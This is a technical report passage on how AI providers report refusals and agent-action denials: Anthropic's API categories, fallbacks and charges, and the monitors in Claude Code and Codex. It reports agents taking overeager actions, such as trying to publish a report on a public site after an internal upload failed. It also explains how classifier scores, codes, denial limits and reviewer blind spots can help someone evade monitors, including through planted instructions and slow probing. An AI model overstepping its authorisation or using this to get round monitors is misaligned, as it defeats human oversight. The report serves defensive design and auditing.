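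An older result about copying simple models shows how much a score can add. Suppose a filter counts two kinds of suspicious word, gives each kind a weight, adds the results to a starting value and converts the total into a probability. It blocks anything with a probability of at least 0.5. Someone sends it three harmless messages:

| First kind of word | Second kind of word | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
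| 0 | 0 | 0.047 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | −2 |

The log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), undo the conversion to a probability. Each use of the first word adds 2 and each use of the second adds 1, so the filter blocks a message when 2*a* + *b* ≥ 3, where *a* and *b* are the counts of the two words. The sender has learned the whole rule from three messages, and the filter allowed all of them, so a limit on denials wouldn't have helped.

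A linear model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, and *d* + 1 suitable queries with exact scores reveal them all. With labels alone, the sender has to find points on the boundary by starting from one allowed and one blocked message and repeatedly testing the midpoint. If the inputs can take any value, each point takes about 20 tries for a precision of one in a million, and *d* points are needed. For ten inputs, that is about 200 queries instead of 11, and many of them would be blocked.

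Guard models are far too complex to copy with a few equations, but a score still makes it easier to find a wording that passes. If a change lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.81, the sender can tell that it helped. With labels alone, both wordings would return "unsafe". An operator should keep scores in the reason record and leave them out of the notice, even for allowed requests.

Hiding the score achieves little if the operator uses an unmodified open guard, because anyone with the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can compute exact scores in private and calculate which changes would lower them fastest. The operator can still keep its thresholds and edited definitions secret.

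### Why it still makes sense to publish the list

A list of hazard categories reveals much less than a score. Someone who asks how to make nerve gas learns almost nothing from a code for indiscriminate weapons, but an honest user may learn, for instance, that a chemistry question looked like a weapons question and needs more context. Developers need the category definitions to decide what their software should do with each code, and outside researchers need them to check whether the guard applies its own rules.

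Disclosing the hazard code can help a sender evade the guard when a request is long or ambiguous. If a prompt covers ten topics and the guard returns S2, the sender knows roughly which part to disguise. The operator can reduce this risk by publishing the taxonomy but omitting the code from notices about the most dangerous categories.

Keeping the list secret wouldn't stop many of the simpler tricks. Ray tested one that needed neither a code nor a score, adding to each of the 35 planted instructions a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. For 8 of 11 models, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

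MLCommons publishes its hazard list and 12,000 practice prompts per language, but keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. Developers can therefore prepare for every category without being able to memorise the test prompts. An operator can likewise publish its own guard's categories and test the guard on private examples, which the operator should replace if they leak.

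## Refusals in the Claude API: categories, fallback models and charges

Anthropic runs safety classifiers on requests sent to its Claude models through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Unlike Llama Guard, these classifiers can't be downloaded, so anyone who wants to test wordings has to use the live service, where Anthropic can count the attempts, charge for them or close the account. When a classifier stops a request, the API returns a reason code. The API can also act on that code by passing the request to another model.

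### What a refusal contains

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as it stood in November 2026, shows Claude Fable 5 refusing a 412-token request. (Fable is Anthropic's most capable line of models open to all customers. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are progressively cheaper.) The refusal arrives as a normal response with the HTTP status code for success. Its content is empty, its stop_reason field has the value "refusal", and its stop_details object contains the reason.

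The most useful part of stop_details is the category, which serves as the reason code:

| Category | Ground for the refusal | Charge if there was no output yet |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Possible cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | Possible biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | A request to write out the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
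| general_harms | Any other area of the usage policy | No |
| null | No named category | No |

The cyber, bio and general_harms categories cover harm to other people, while frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction enforce Anthropic's terms against building rival models or copying its own. An auditor who counted every refusal as a dangerous request would include requests from developers who only asked for a "reasoning" field in the model's output, a common cause of reasoning_extraction refusals. Developers who see this code can instead ask for a short explanation of the answer, or read the reasoning summary that the API provides separately.

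Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value for the category, so developers can't count on a more specific one replacing it later. Their software should check stop_reason to detect refusals and use the category only to choose a response. A program that looked only for the five named categories would mistake a refusal whose category is null for an empty answer.

The explanation is a sentence for people to read, and Anthropic tells developers to display it but not to parse it, because the wording may change. Anthropic's own samples already differ, although the code is "cyber" in both. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide from 9 June, has a sample explanation that refers to "violative cyber content". A week later, the sample in the main documentation was "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The newer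 sentence adds no information to the code, so showing it to users reveals nothing more than the code would.

The last field, recommended_model, appears only if the developer has asked the API to retry refused requests on another model. It contains the name of a suggested model to try directly when the API had to skip the retry, for example because the other model had reached its rate limit (the cap on requests in a given time).

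An overloaded server returns an error, not a refusal, so software can easily tell an outage from a judgement that a request is dangerous. But a developer who monitors only errors will never notice the refusals, so Anthropic advises developers to log refusals separately. Some client software converts refusals into errors. For example, *llm-anthropic 0.28* (Willison, 2026) announced a plugin that turns each refusal into an exception, a kind of error that a program can catch by name.

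The model can also decline a request without a classifier. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists these cases as ordinary text responses. They have no reason code, so an operator who counts only coded refusals will miss them.

### How the category selects the next model

If a developer sets the "fallbacks" parameter to "default" and a classifier refuses a request, the API looks up the refusal's category and runs the same request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. If Anthropic recommends none, the refusal stands. This is the case for reasoning_extraction, where the remedy is to change the prompt.

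Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model according to what the model can do. A refused request can therefore go to a less capable model without defeating the monitor's purpose, because that model can do less harm with it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it offered the older Opus 4.8 as the fallback for every topic in biology and cybersecurity. Bricken and colleagues call Fable's safeguards "deliberately conservative" and acknowledge that they sometimes stop harmless technical work. They present the fallback as a way to release a stronger model sooner for everything else. When the safeguards wrongly stop an honest user's request, the user can often still get an answer from the fallback model, though a weaker one.

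Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model. Developers who want to know in advance which models may answer can list up to three fallback models that Anthropic permits. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted choices for Fable 5.1, and only Sonnet 5 for Sonnet 5.5. The API tries the developer's models in order, so the choice of fallback no longer depends on the refusal's category.

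The billing rules also favour switching models over rewording the request. A model keeps a processed copy of the conversation in a cache, and switching normally costs extra because the second model has to build its own copy. Anthropic refunds the extra cost only if the retry arrives within five minutes with the prompt unchanged. Resending the same request to the same model usually brings another refusal.

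A fallback setting applies to a single request, so if an agent hands parts of its work to other agents, each of their calls needs its own setting. Otherwise a refusal can stop one part of the job while the rest continues.

### One refused request, step by step

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample record of a request that Fable 5 refuses and Opus 4.8 answers. (The message is only "Hello, Claude", as a placeholder.)

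1. The developer sends the request to Fable 5 and lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback.
2. A classifier refuses the request before Fable 5 produces any output. The record shows 535 input tokens for this attempt and the category "cyber".
3. The API runs the request on Opus 4.8, which reads 412 tokens and writes 264.
4. The developer receives one response. It identifies Opus 4.8 as the model that answered, and the content begins with a "fallback" block that records both models and the category. The answer follows, and a list at the end gives the tokens for each attempt.

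Because the request ended in an answer, stop_reason has its usual value for a finished response and stop_details is null. Software that checks only these two fields will miss the refusal, because its category is recorded only in the fallback block. A copy of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* from 16 June shows the block with only the two models and no category. At that time, a successful retry left no record of the reason, so an auditor couldn't count such refusals by category.

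The category also changes the price. Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so its part of the work costs about $0.0087. The refused attempt is free because the category is cyber. If the category had been bio, Anthropic would have charged for Fable 5's 535 tokens at $10 per million, which would have added $0.0054, or 62%.

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to Opus 4.8, so the developer doesn't pay for a refusal on every turn. The responses to these requests contain no fallback block or category, because no classifier refused those requests. An auditor who wants to know why the weaker model answered has to find the original refusal, so the operator should copy its category into the reason record for each later turn.

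### From a bare refusal to a category

Anthropic introduced the "refusal" value with the Claude 4 models in May 2025. Zed (2025), which makes a code editor, added support for it on 23 May. At that stage the value came with no explanation. A copy of Anthropic's documentation from 12 September 2025 states that "No additional refusal message is included", leaving developers to write their own.

This was hard on honest users, because the filters sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* admitted this, and its general advice was to leave out encoded text and long strings of hexadecimal digits, simplify instructions, or switch to the older Sonnet 4. Anthropic thus published a list of likely triggers for everyone but did not tell users why their own requests had been blocked.

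A category would have added little at that time, because Sonnet 4.5's filters covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Categories became more useful as Anthropic added classifiers for unrelated subjects. A copy of Anthropic's Ruby library from 10 April 2026 has fields for a category and an explanation, but Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* still showed refusals without them on 13 May. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date the public documentation of stop_details to 28 May, when the possible categories were cyber, bio and null.

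Anthropic then added reasoning_extraction to the list on 9 June, together with the first version of the fallback feature. The copy of the documentation from 16 June also includes frontier_llm. Anthropic introduced default routing by category on 24 July, and general_harms was on the list by 24 November.

The list grew from two named categories to five in six months, and a refusal doesn't include a version number for the list. Software can cope by treating any unfamiliar category as a generic refusal. Counts over time are harder to correct, because some refusals that would have been null in June may now be general_harms. A fall in null refusals therefore wouldn't show that users were sending fewer bad requests.

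### What 10,000 refusals cost

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that arrive before any output. By mid-June, these refusals didn't count towards rate limits either. Anyone could then send as many forbidden requests as they liked and receive a category for each one without charge, which is close to ideal for probing.

On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals in three categories: bio, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction. It says that it measures few false positives in these categories and that the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If a refusal comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the output so far, whatever the category.

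The table applies the input prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* to 10,000 refusals in a charged category. The shorter requests have 412 tokens each, the same as the sample refusal, for a total of 4.12 million tokens.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | 10,000 requests of 412 tokens | 10,000 requests of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $32.96 | $800 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $16.48 | $400 |
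| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $8.24 | $200 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.41 | $10 |

These sums wouldn't stop anyone who seriously wanted help with a biological weapon. Systematic probing may also cost less than the table's figures, because caching can lower the price for someone who varies only the end of a long prompt. If 9,000 of the 10,000 tokens stay the same and the usual discount applies, the $800 for Fable 5.2 falls to about $98. A refusal is still cheaper than an answer, and a Fable 5.2 request with 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens costs about four times as much when the model answers it as when it refuses.

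The charge matters more for commercial copying, which takes huge numbers of requests. A million refusals of 10,000 tokens each would cost $80,000 on Fable 5.2 without caching. The charge therefore suits frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction better than bio, where one successful request may be enough to do harm. For bio, rate limits probably do more. By November, refused requests counted towards them again, a less visible change that restricts how fast someone can probe, whatever their budget.

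Honest users pay the same charge when a classifier wrongly refuses their requests. Suppose a biology company sends Fable 5.2 10,000 requests a day, each of 10,000 tokens, and the classifier wrongly refuses 2% of them. The company pays $16 a day for the 200 refusals, on top of whatever the fallback model costs. That is a small part of its $800 daily input bill, and the fallback model's weaker answers are likely to be the bigger loss.

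Still, Anthropic's justification is less reassuring for this company than for most customers. False positives could be rare across all users but common among biologists, who send only a small share of the traffic. The number of false positives also depends on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. If a classifier is supposed to stop nearly all advanced biology on Fable, refusing a harmless question about proteins may count as correct. Anthropic's documentation gives no false-positive rates, and the only refund it mentions for a wrongful refusal is for the extra caching cost.

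Charging for refusals also slightly weakens Anthropic's incentive to correct them. Some of Visa's fees work the other way, charging banks that send too many vague decline codes. Anthropic could also follow Visa in allowing some free refusals before the charges begin. With 20 free refusals a day, most small users would never pay for a false positive, while someone who sent 10,000 forbidden requests in a day from one account would still pay for 9,980 of them.

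### What the category, the bill and the timing reveal

The category has six possible values for a refusal and one for an allowed request, so it carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, compared with 14 bits for Llama Guard's codes. It identifies a broad subject but not the phrase that caused the refusal or how close the request came to passing. Like a hazard code, it helps an attacker mainly when a request covers several subjects or disguises its real one.

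Customers learn nothing new from the bill as long as they can see the category. If Anthropic hid a sensitive category such as bio by returning null instead, customers could narrow it down to three categories from the charge, much as Visa's retry fees can expose a merged decline code. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to charge for every null refusal or for none.

A developer with enough traffic can reconstruct most of the default routing from their own logs, because each fallback response shows which category led to which model. Anthropic says it chooses the fallback model itself so that developers don't have to update their lists when the recommendations change.

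Anthropic's classifiers check the request and then the answer as the model writes it, so a refusal partway through the answer shows that the request passed the first check. If the developer streams the response, sending text as the model produces it, the recipient has also seen part of the answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard this text, but someone probing the classifier would keep it. Without streaming, a fallback response leaves out the partial answer. For sensitive subjects, an operator can prevent this leak by holding back the text until the check is complete, though this slows the response.

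OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes another kind of delay. Some requests in these fields get an extra automated check, which can slow even permitted answers. OpenAI stresses that a notice about the check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. But the user can infer from the notice that something in the request, or in their recent activity, triggered the check.

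### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft return

OpenAI's codes often describe the account and not just the request. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models, and later requests return the error code cyber_policy. Rewording them won't help. Developers can send OpenAI an identifier for each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one person after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may block the developer's whole organisation.

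According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, the company can block an identifier from all future requests to the model after a high-confidence violation, and it cannot currently unblock individual identifiers. The consequences can be severe for someone OpenAI wrongly suspects. Anthropic introduced a comparable system in October 2026. Developers can tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, and can check whether it has restricted or banned that customer.

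OpenAI also has a separate alert for actions that may be unintended, with four possible types: data transfer, data access, destructive activity and "other". The blocked email at the start of this report would fit the first. Each alert can include a "customer-safe description", but OpenAI derives it from the type, so, like Anthropic's newer explanation, it adds no information beyond the code. Another field records whether OpenAI registered a block, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't confirm that the response stopped. An auditor should therefore record any side effects as unknown.

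Google returns an error when a filter stops a request to its Gemini models. Google's *Safety settings* lists four codes: safety, jailbreak, prohibited_content and blocklist. The safety code can refer to the request or the answer, while the other three refer only to the request. The jailbreak code is unusual because it describes the user's method rather than the subject of the request. It means the user tried to trick the model into ignoring its rules. An honest user who gets this code knows to remove the odd phrasing, but an attacker learns that the filter recognised the trick.

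According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, protections against severe harms such as child exploitation and cyberattacks are always on, while developers choose the filter thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. These adjustable filters are off by default in the newer models, so a low count of safety errors may only mean that nobody turned them on.

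Google's cloud service has its own codes, and *Safety and content filters* includes ones for prohibited content, for other reasons and for an unspecified reason. For images, Google returns support numbers such as 58061214 and publishes a table of what they mean. Sample code in Google's *Generate text with safety settings* also prints a probability score and a severity for each category. As with any other classifier score, passing these on to users reveals much more than a code would.

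Microsoft's service for OpenAI models blocks a request if the severity of content in the user's prompt or the model's answer exceeds the threshold for a risk category. It then returns an error that names the category. Developers can configure these policies.

| Service | How the block arrives | What the code describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Normal response | The subject of the request, or the contract term it breaks |
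| OpenAI (cyber_policy) | Error | Loss of access after suspicious activity |
| Google (Gemini) | Error | The kind of filter, or the user's method |
| Microsoft | Error | The risk category of the content |

Developers who use several providers need separate codes in their own reason taxonomy for a refused request and a restricted account. Anthropic's "cyber" is a judgement about one request, which another Claude model can often answer, while OpenAI's similarly named cyber_policy means that OpenAI has suspended access. A program that treated them the same would either give up on requests that another model could handle or keep sending requests from an account that OpenAI has already flagged.

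## Coding agents: what a blocked agent is told

Anthropic and OpenAI also make coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. The monitor judges these agents' actions instead of requests for text. When it blocks an action, the agent itself receives the reason and can try something else within seconds.

Anthropic and OpenAI first relied on users to approve risky commands. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users had probably stopped reading the requests. Each company therefore built a second model to review them. Anthropic launched auto mode for its agent, Claude Code, on 24 March (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and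 OpenAI released Auto-review for its agent, Codex, in April.

### One refused upload, three answers

Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

In the November 2026 version of Claude Code, the agent would probably receive the reason "[Data Exfiltration]", the name of the rule that the action matched. The user would see the same name in a short notice and could print the rule's full wording with a command. A developer can connect a hook, a program that Claude Code runs at set moments. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* shows that the record a hook receives after a denial contains the tool, the exact command, the session and the reason.

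Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that normally has no network access, so it would have to ask for an exception to publish the report. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a separate reviewer agent judges the request and writes a rationale, for example, that the user only asked for an upload to the internal drive. Codex receives the rationale with an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. It may continue with a "materially safer alternative" or stop and ask the user.

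The software company Redpanda sells a gateway that passes requests between agents and language models. It checks the text that the agent sends to the model and the text that comes back, but not the upload. If the report contained customers' bank details, which the operator had banned, and the agent sent it to the model, the gateway would return HTTP 403, the web's general error for a forbidden request, with the code guardrail_intervened. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* shows that agents get this code whichever rule caused the block. The operator can find the details in the trace, a step-by-step record of the request.

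| | Claude Code | Codex | Redpanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the agent | Rule name | Free-text rationale | One generic code |
| Detail for the operator | Tool, exact input and rule name | Action, risk level, user authorisation and rationale | Trace and, for some models, an audit log that names the rule set |
| If the check fails | A fixed text instead of a rule name | A separate status for timeouts | HTTP 502 |

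### How Claude Code reaches a verdict

Most actions never reach Claude Code's classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules for what to allow, ask about or deny. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. The classifier checks nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests.

In the design from spring, the classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to block if in doubt and outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict. This second stage takes fairly little compute because it runs rarely and can reuse the cached input from the first. Any rule name has to come from the second stage, since the first outputs only a yes or a no.

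The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for its action, and instructions planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, the classifier may not be able to determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

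Anthropic changed several parts of this design between the spring post and the November documentation:

| | Spring 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier model | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 by default |
| Where the check runs | In separate requests from Claude Code | Often on the server, as part of the agent's own model requests |
| Pushing code to a project's main branch | Blocked | Allowed, but the classifier still checks the content |
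| Rules that the user can't override in conversation | None described | Data exfiltration, plus any the operator adds |
| Unattended run reaches the denial limit | Claude Code ends the run | The run continues |

Claude Code now also tells the classifier whether a command would destroy unsaved changes, and hooks can add short notes about a tool's output. Both restore some information Anthropic had left out to protect the classifier from manipulation.

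### Hard rules, soft rules and the user's intent

The classifier applies its rules in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in four tiers:

1. A hard rule blocks the action whatever the user has said.
2. A soft rule blocks the action unless one of the next two tiers clears it.
3. An allow rule makes an exception to a soft rule.
4. Explicit user intent clears any soft block that remains.

Force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history, falls under a soft rule. A user can authorise it by writing "force-push this branch", but not by writing "clean up the repo". Anthropic says "you can force-push" is also too vague, because the message has to name what makes the action dangerous, in this case the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new approval.

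The upload to the public site falls under a hard rule, so the user can't approve it by replying "go ahead". They would have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If the destination were a company server that the classifier didn't recognise, the user could add it to the list of trusted services, and sending data there would no longer count as exfiltration.

The rule name doesn't show which tier the rule belongs to, so a program that asks the user for permission only when permission would help has to look up the tier. Companies also need to choose the tier carefully, because a developer's own allow rule can override the company's soft rules. To ban an action outright, a company needs a hard rule or, better, a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

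### When the reviewer reaches no verdict

Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier gives no usable answer, but it gives the agent a different message. If the classifier's model is unavailable, the message includes the cause when Claude Code can identify it, such as a timeout or a rate limit. If Claude Code can't parse the answer, the message is "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". According to Anthropic's *Error reference* from May 2026, retrying usually works in both cases.

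A third case is the API refusals described earlier. The classifier is a Claude model, and its request includes parts of the conversation. If the conversation contains, say, malware that the user is analysing, the API's safety check may refuse the request. Retrying doesn't help, because every retry would contain the same text. Claude Code therefore tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should move on to other tasks.

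These denials don't count towards the denial limit. Anthropic notes that they did before version 2.1.225, and that the agent received the same message as for a real block. In those versions, an agent could reach the limit just by attempting harmless actions that the classifier had never judged.

Codex had a similar problem. Its terminal interface didn't distinguish timeouts from policy denials until a fix in April 2026, according to *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, a developer's guide (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI now reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Redpanda's gateway returns a 502 error when the check itself fails and a 403 when a request is denied, so software can tell the two apart without reading the message.

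Claude Code's hook record uses the same "reason" field for actions judged dangerous and for failures to reach a judgment. The field can contain "[Data Exfiltration]", a statement that auto mode couldn't evaluate the action, or "Classifier unavailable". A separate field for the verdict would keep outages out of the count of dangerous actions.

### Risk and authorisation in Codex

The Codex reviewer's record rates the risk of an action separately from whether the user authorised it. Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* shows a sample from April 2026, when OpenAI still marked the format as unstable. The sample covers a command that would add the account "codex" to the computer's administrators. Its status is "denied", its risk level is "high" and its user authorisation is "low".

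According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, actions of low or medium risk can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule. The reviewer always denies critical-risk actions.

An enforcement point can use these fields to decide whether to ask the user. Asking may solve the problem when the risk is high and the authorisation is low, but it is pointless when the risk is critical. Claude Code's rule name alone doesn't provide enough information to make this decision.

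However, neither field gives the reason for the denial. Sending out a password and deleting a database could each produce "high" and "low", and only the free-text rationale would distinguish them. An operator who wants to alert the security team about the first and the database team about the second also needs a reason code.

The reviewer also gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. Its input usually includes the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and relevant tool output. It can also run read-only checks, so it can find out where "job abc123" came from. But it reads text written by the agent or an outsider, which Anthropic deliberately withholds from its classifier. In Anthropic's tests on overeager actions, a classifier that read the agent's messages and the tool output did worse.

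### How often the reviewers are wrong

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic collected 52 such actions from real sessions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's reviewer on synthetic cases of the same problem.

| Reviewer and test | Sample | Result |
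|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Claude Code, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Claude Code, synthetic data exfiltration | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Codex, real requests to leave the sandbox | Not given | 99.1% approved |
| Codex, synthetic overeager actions | Not given | 90.3% caught |
| Codex, synthetic planted instructions | Not given | 99.3% caught |

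Claude Code's second stage removes most false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. It reduced the false positive rate from 8.5% to about 0.4%. On the overeager actions, it raised the false negative rate from 6.6% to 17%, wrongly clearing about one in nine of those the first stage had caught.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Most of the examined misses therefore came from the fourth tier, explicit intent. Anthropic hadn't found a change to the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

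OpenAI's 90.3% corresponds to a miss rate of 9.7%, but this doesn't show that its reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because synthetic cases can be easier or harder than real ones and OpenAI's test set may contain other kinds of overeager action. The 99.1% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's false positive rate either, because it measures how often the reviewer approved requests that users had approved. Users approve almost everything, so the reviewer may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%.

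OpenAI also gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without a review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after three it stopped and asked the user. Without Auto-review, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. Seven denials are too few to judge how well agents recover, but Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

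As with intrusion alerts, most blocks can be mistakes even at a low false positive rate. Suppose one in 1,000 actions is dangerous and Claude Code's spring error rates apply. Among 100,000 actions, the classifier would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400, so about one block in six would be correct. The payroll company Gusto found a denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. Most of Gusto's denials could therefore be mistakes.

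Later tests give a better idea of how auto mode compares with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers were working in a test environment and may have been less careful than on their own projects. But their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with people getting tired of approving requests.

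Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products using planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helps, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models without it. It is more informative about Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and no reviewer. Auto-review and its sandbox together prevented about two-thirds of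 these. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

### What happens after three denials

Both companies limit how often the reviewer can block an agent. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one user message.

| | Denials in a row | Longer count | What the limit triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a user present | 3 | 20 in the session | Auto mode pauses and the user decides |
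| Claude Code unattended | 3 | 20 in the session | The action stays blocked, but the agent keeps working |
| Codex | 3 | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the turn | Codex warns the user and aborts the turn |

The limit on consecutive denials catches an agent that keeps trying the same thing. In Codex, any result other than a denial resets this count, so an agent that alternates between forbidden and harmless requests never reaches the limit. The longer counts are meant to catch such an agent.

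Claude Code's limit of 20 denials applies to the whole session, and the count resets only after reaching that limit. Codex counts only denials in the last 50 reviews of the current turn. An agent that stayed at nine denials in every 50 reviews could therefore collect 90 in a turn of 500 reviews without triggering the limit. Codex's window suits honest agents better on long tasks, where a few false positives would otherwise add up. An operator worried about slow probing could keep the window and add a limit on total denials per session.

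If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% in three attempts and 98% in twenty. Real attempts tend to resemble each other, so the classifier will often repeat its verdict, and later attempts will raise the chance by less than these figures imply.

Limits can also stop honest agents. In practice, false positives come in clusters. If they were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 of them. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If it doesn't recognise the company's file server, it may block three harmless uploads in a row. Asking the user works well here, because they can approve the upload and add the server to the trusted list.

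In an unattended run, there is nobody to ask. In spring, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit, which Anthropic called the "backstop" against an agent that kept pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. By November, Claude Code let the run continue. A few false positives therefore no longer end a long overnight task, but the limit also no longer restricts probing in these runs. An operator can use the denial hook to count blocks and have its own software end the run.

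Under server-side review, by contrast, Claude Code does stop an unattended run after ten responses in a row without a verdict. This makes sense, since an agent can do little useful work if nothing gets reviewed. However, a working reviewer can't end the run by repeatedly blocking actions it finds dangerous, even though a long series of such blocks should be at least as worrying as an outage.

OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues give such attempts as a reason for stopping the agent after repeated denials, but don't report how often they occur. In their red-teaming, people and AI systems tried to break the reviewer and found cases where it could be misled into approving commands. OpenAI was working on fixes at the time and warned that it didn't expect a system of this kind to offer firm guarantees. A limit on denials doesn't help if the reviewer approves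 the first attempt. Auto-review also doesn't see what an agent does inside the sandbox.

Users can overrule both reviewers. In Codex, the approval covers one retry of exactly the same action, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In Claude Code, the user can mark a denied action for retry, and the agent receives a message that it may try again. The operator should record each override next to the original reason, because repeated overrides of one rule suggest that the rule is too broad.

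### Rule name or rationale?

A rule name is much easier to use for enforcement than free text. A hook can page the security team for "[Data Exfiltration]" and just log "[Irreversible Local Destruction]". With Codex, the same program could act on the risk level, but the kind of harm appears only in the free text.

Claude Code's rule names are still not a proper reason taxonomy. Anthropic promises a name only "in most sessions", so a program that reads the names needs a default for when there isn't one. Users can also add or replace rules, so two teams could use the same name for different rules. The same can happen with guard models that take their policy at run time.

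An auditor can use rule names to count blocks by rule, provided the operator stores the rules in force with each record. But a rule name doesn't show why the classifier matched a particular command to that rule. If the classifier blocks a push of 40 files as exfiltration, the auditor may have to search all 40 for the problem.

A rationale can describe the problem directly, but it can also be wrong. The rationale in Vaughan's sample record is that the command tries to modify /etc/passwd, the file that lists a Linux computer's accounts. But the command changes group membership, which Linux stores in /etc/group. The denial is still reasonable because the command would give the agent's account more power, but an auditor who relied on the rationale would check the wrong file.

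Vaughan also suggests using the authorisation field as evidence that a company restricts access to authorised users. The field is not enough to show this, because it contains a model's estimate of whether the user wanted the action, and a user can clearly request something that the company has never allowed them to do.

A rule name is often enough for an honest agent. After seeing "[Data Exfiltration]", the agent with the report can return to the internal drive or ask the user where to put the file. It knows what it just tried, so it only needs to know which rule it broke. A rationale helps more when an action has many parts. If one of the 40 files contains a password, a rationale can identify the file, and the agent can then remove the password or disguise it.

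A rule's published wording can fill some of this gap. Claude Code blocks certain delete commands if the target is a variable, since the classifier can't see its value. Anthropic explains that the block clears when the agent repeats the command with the actual path. This is a good disclosure because following it gives the classifier the information it needs, and the classifier can still block the command if the path leads to something important.

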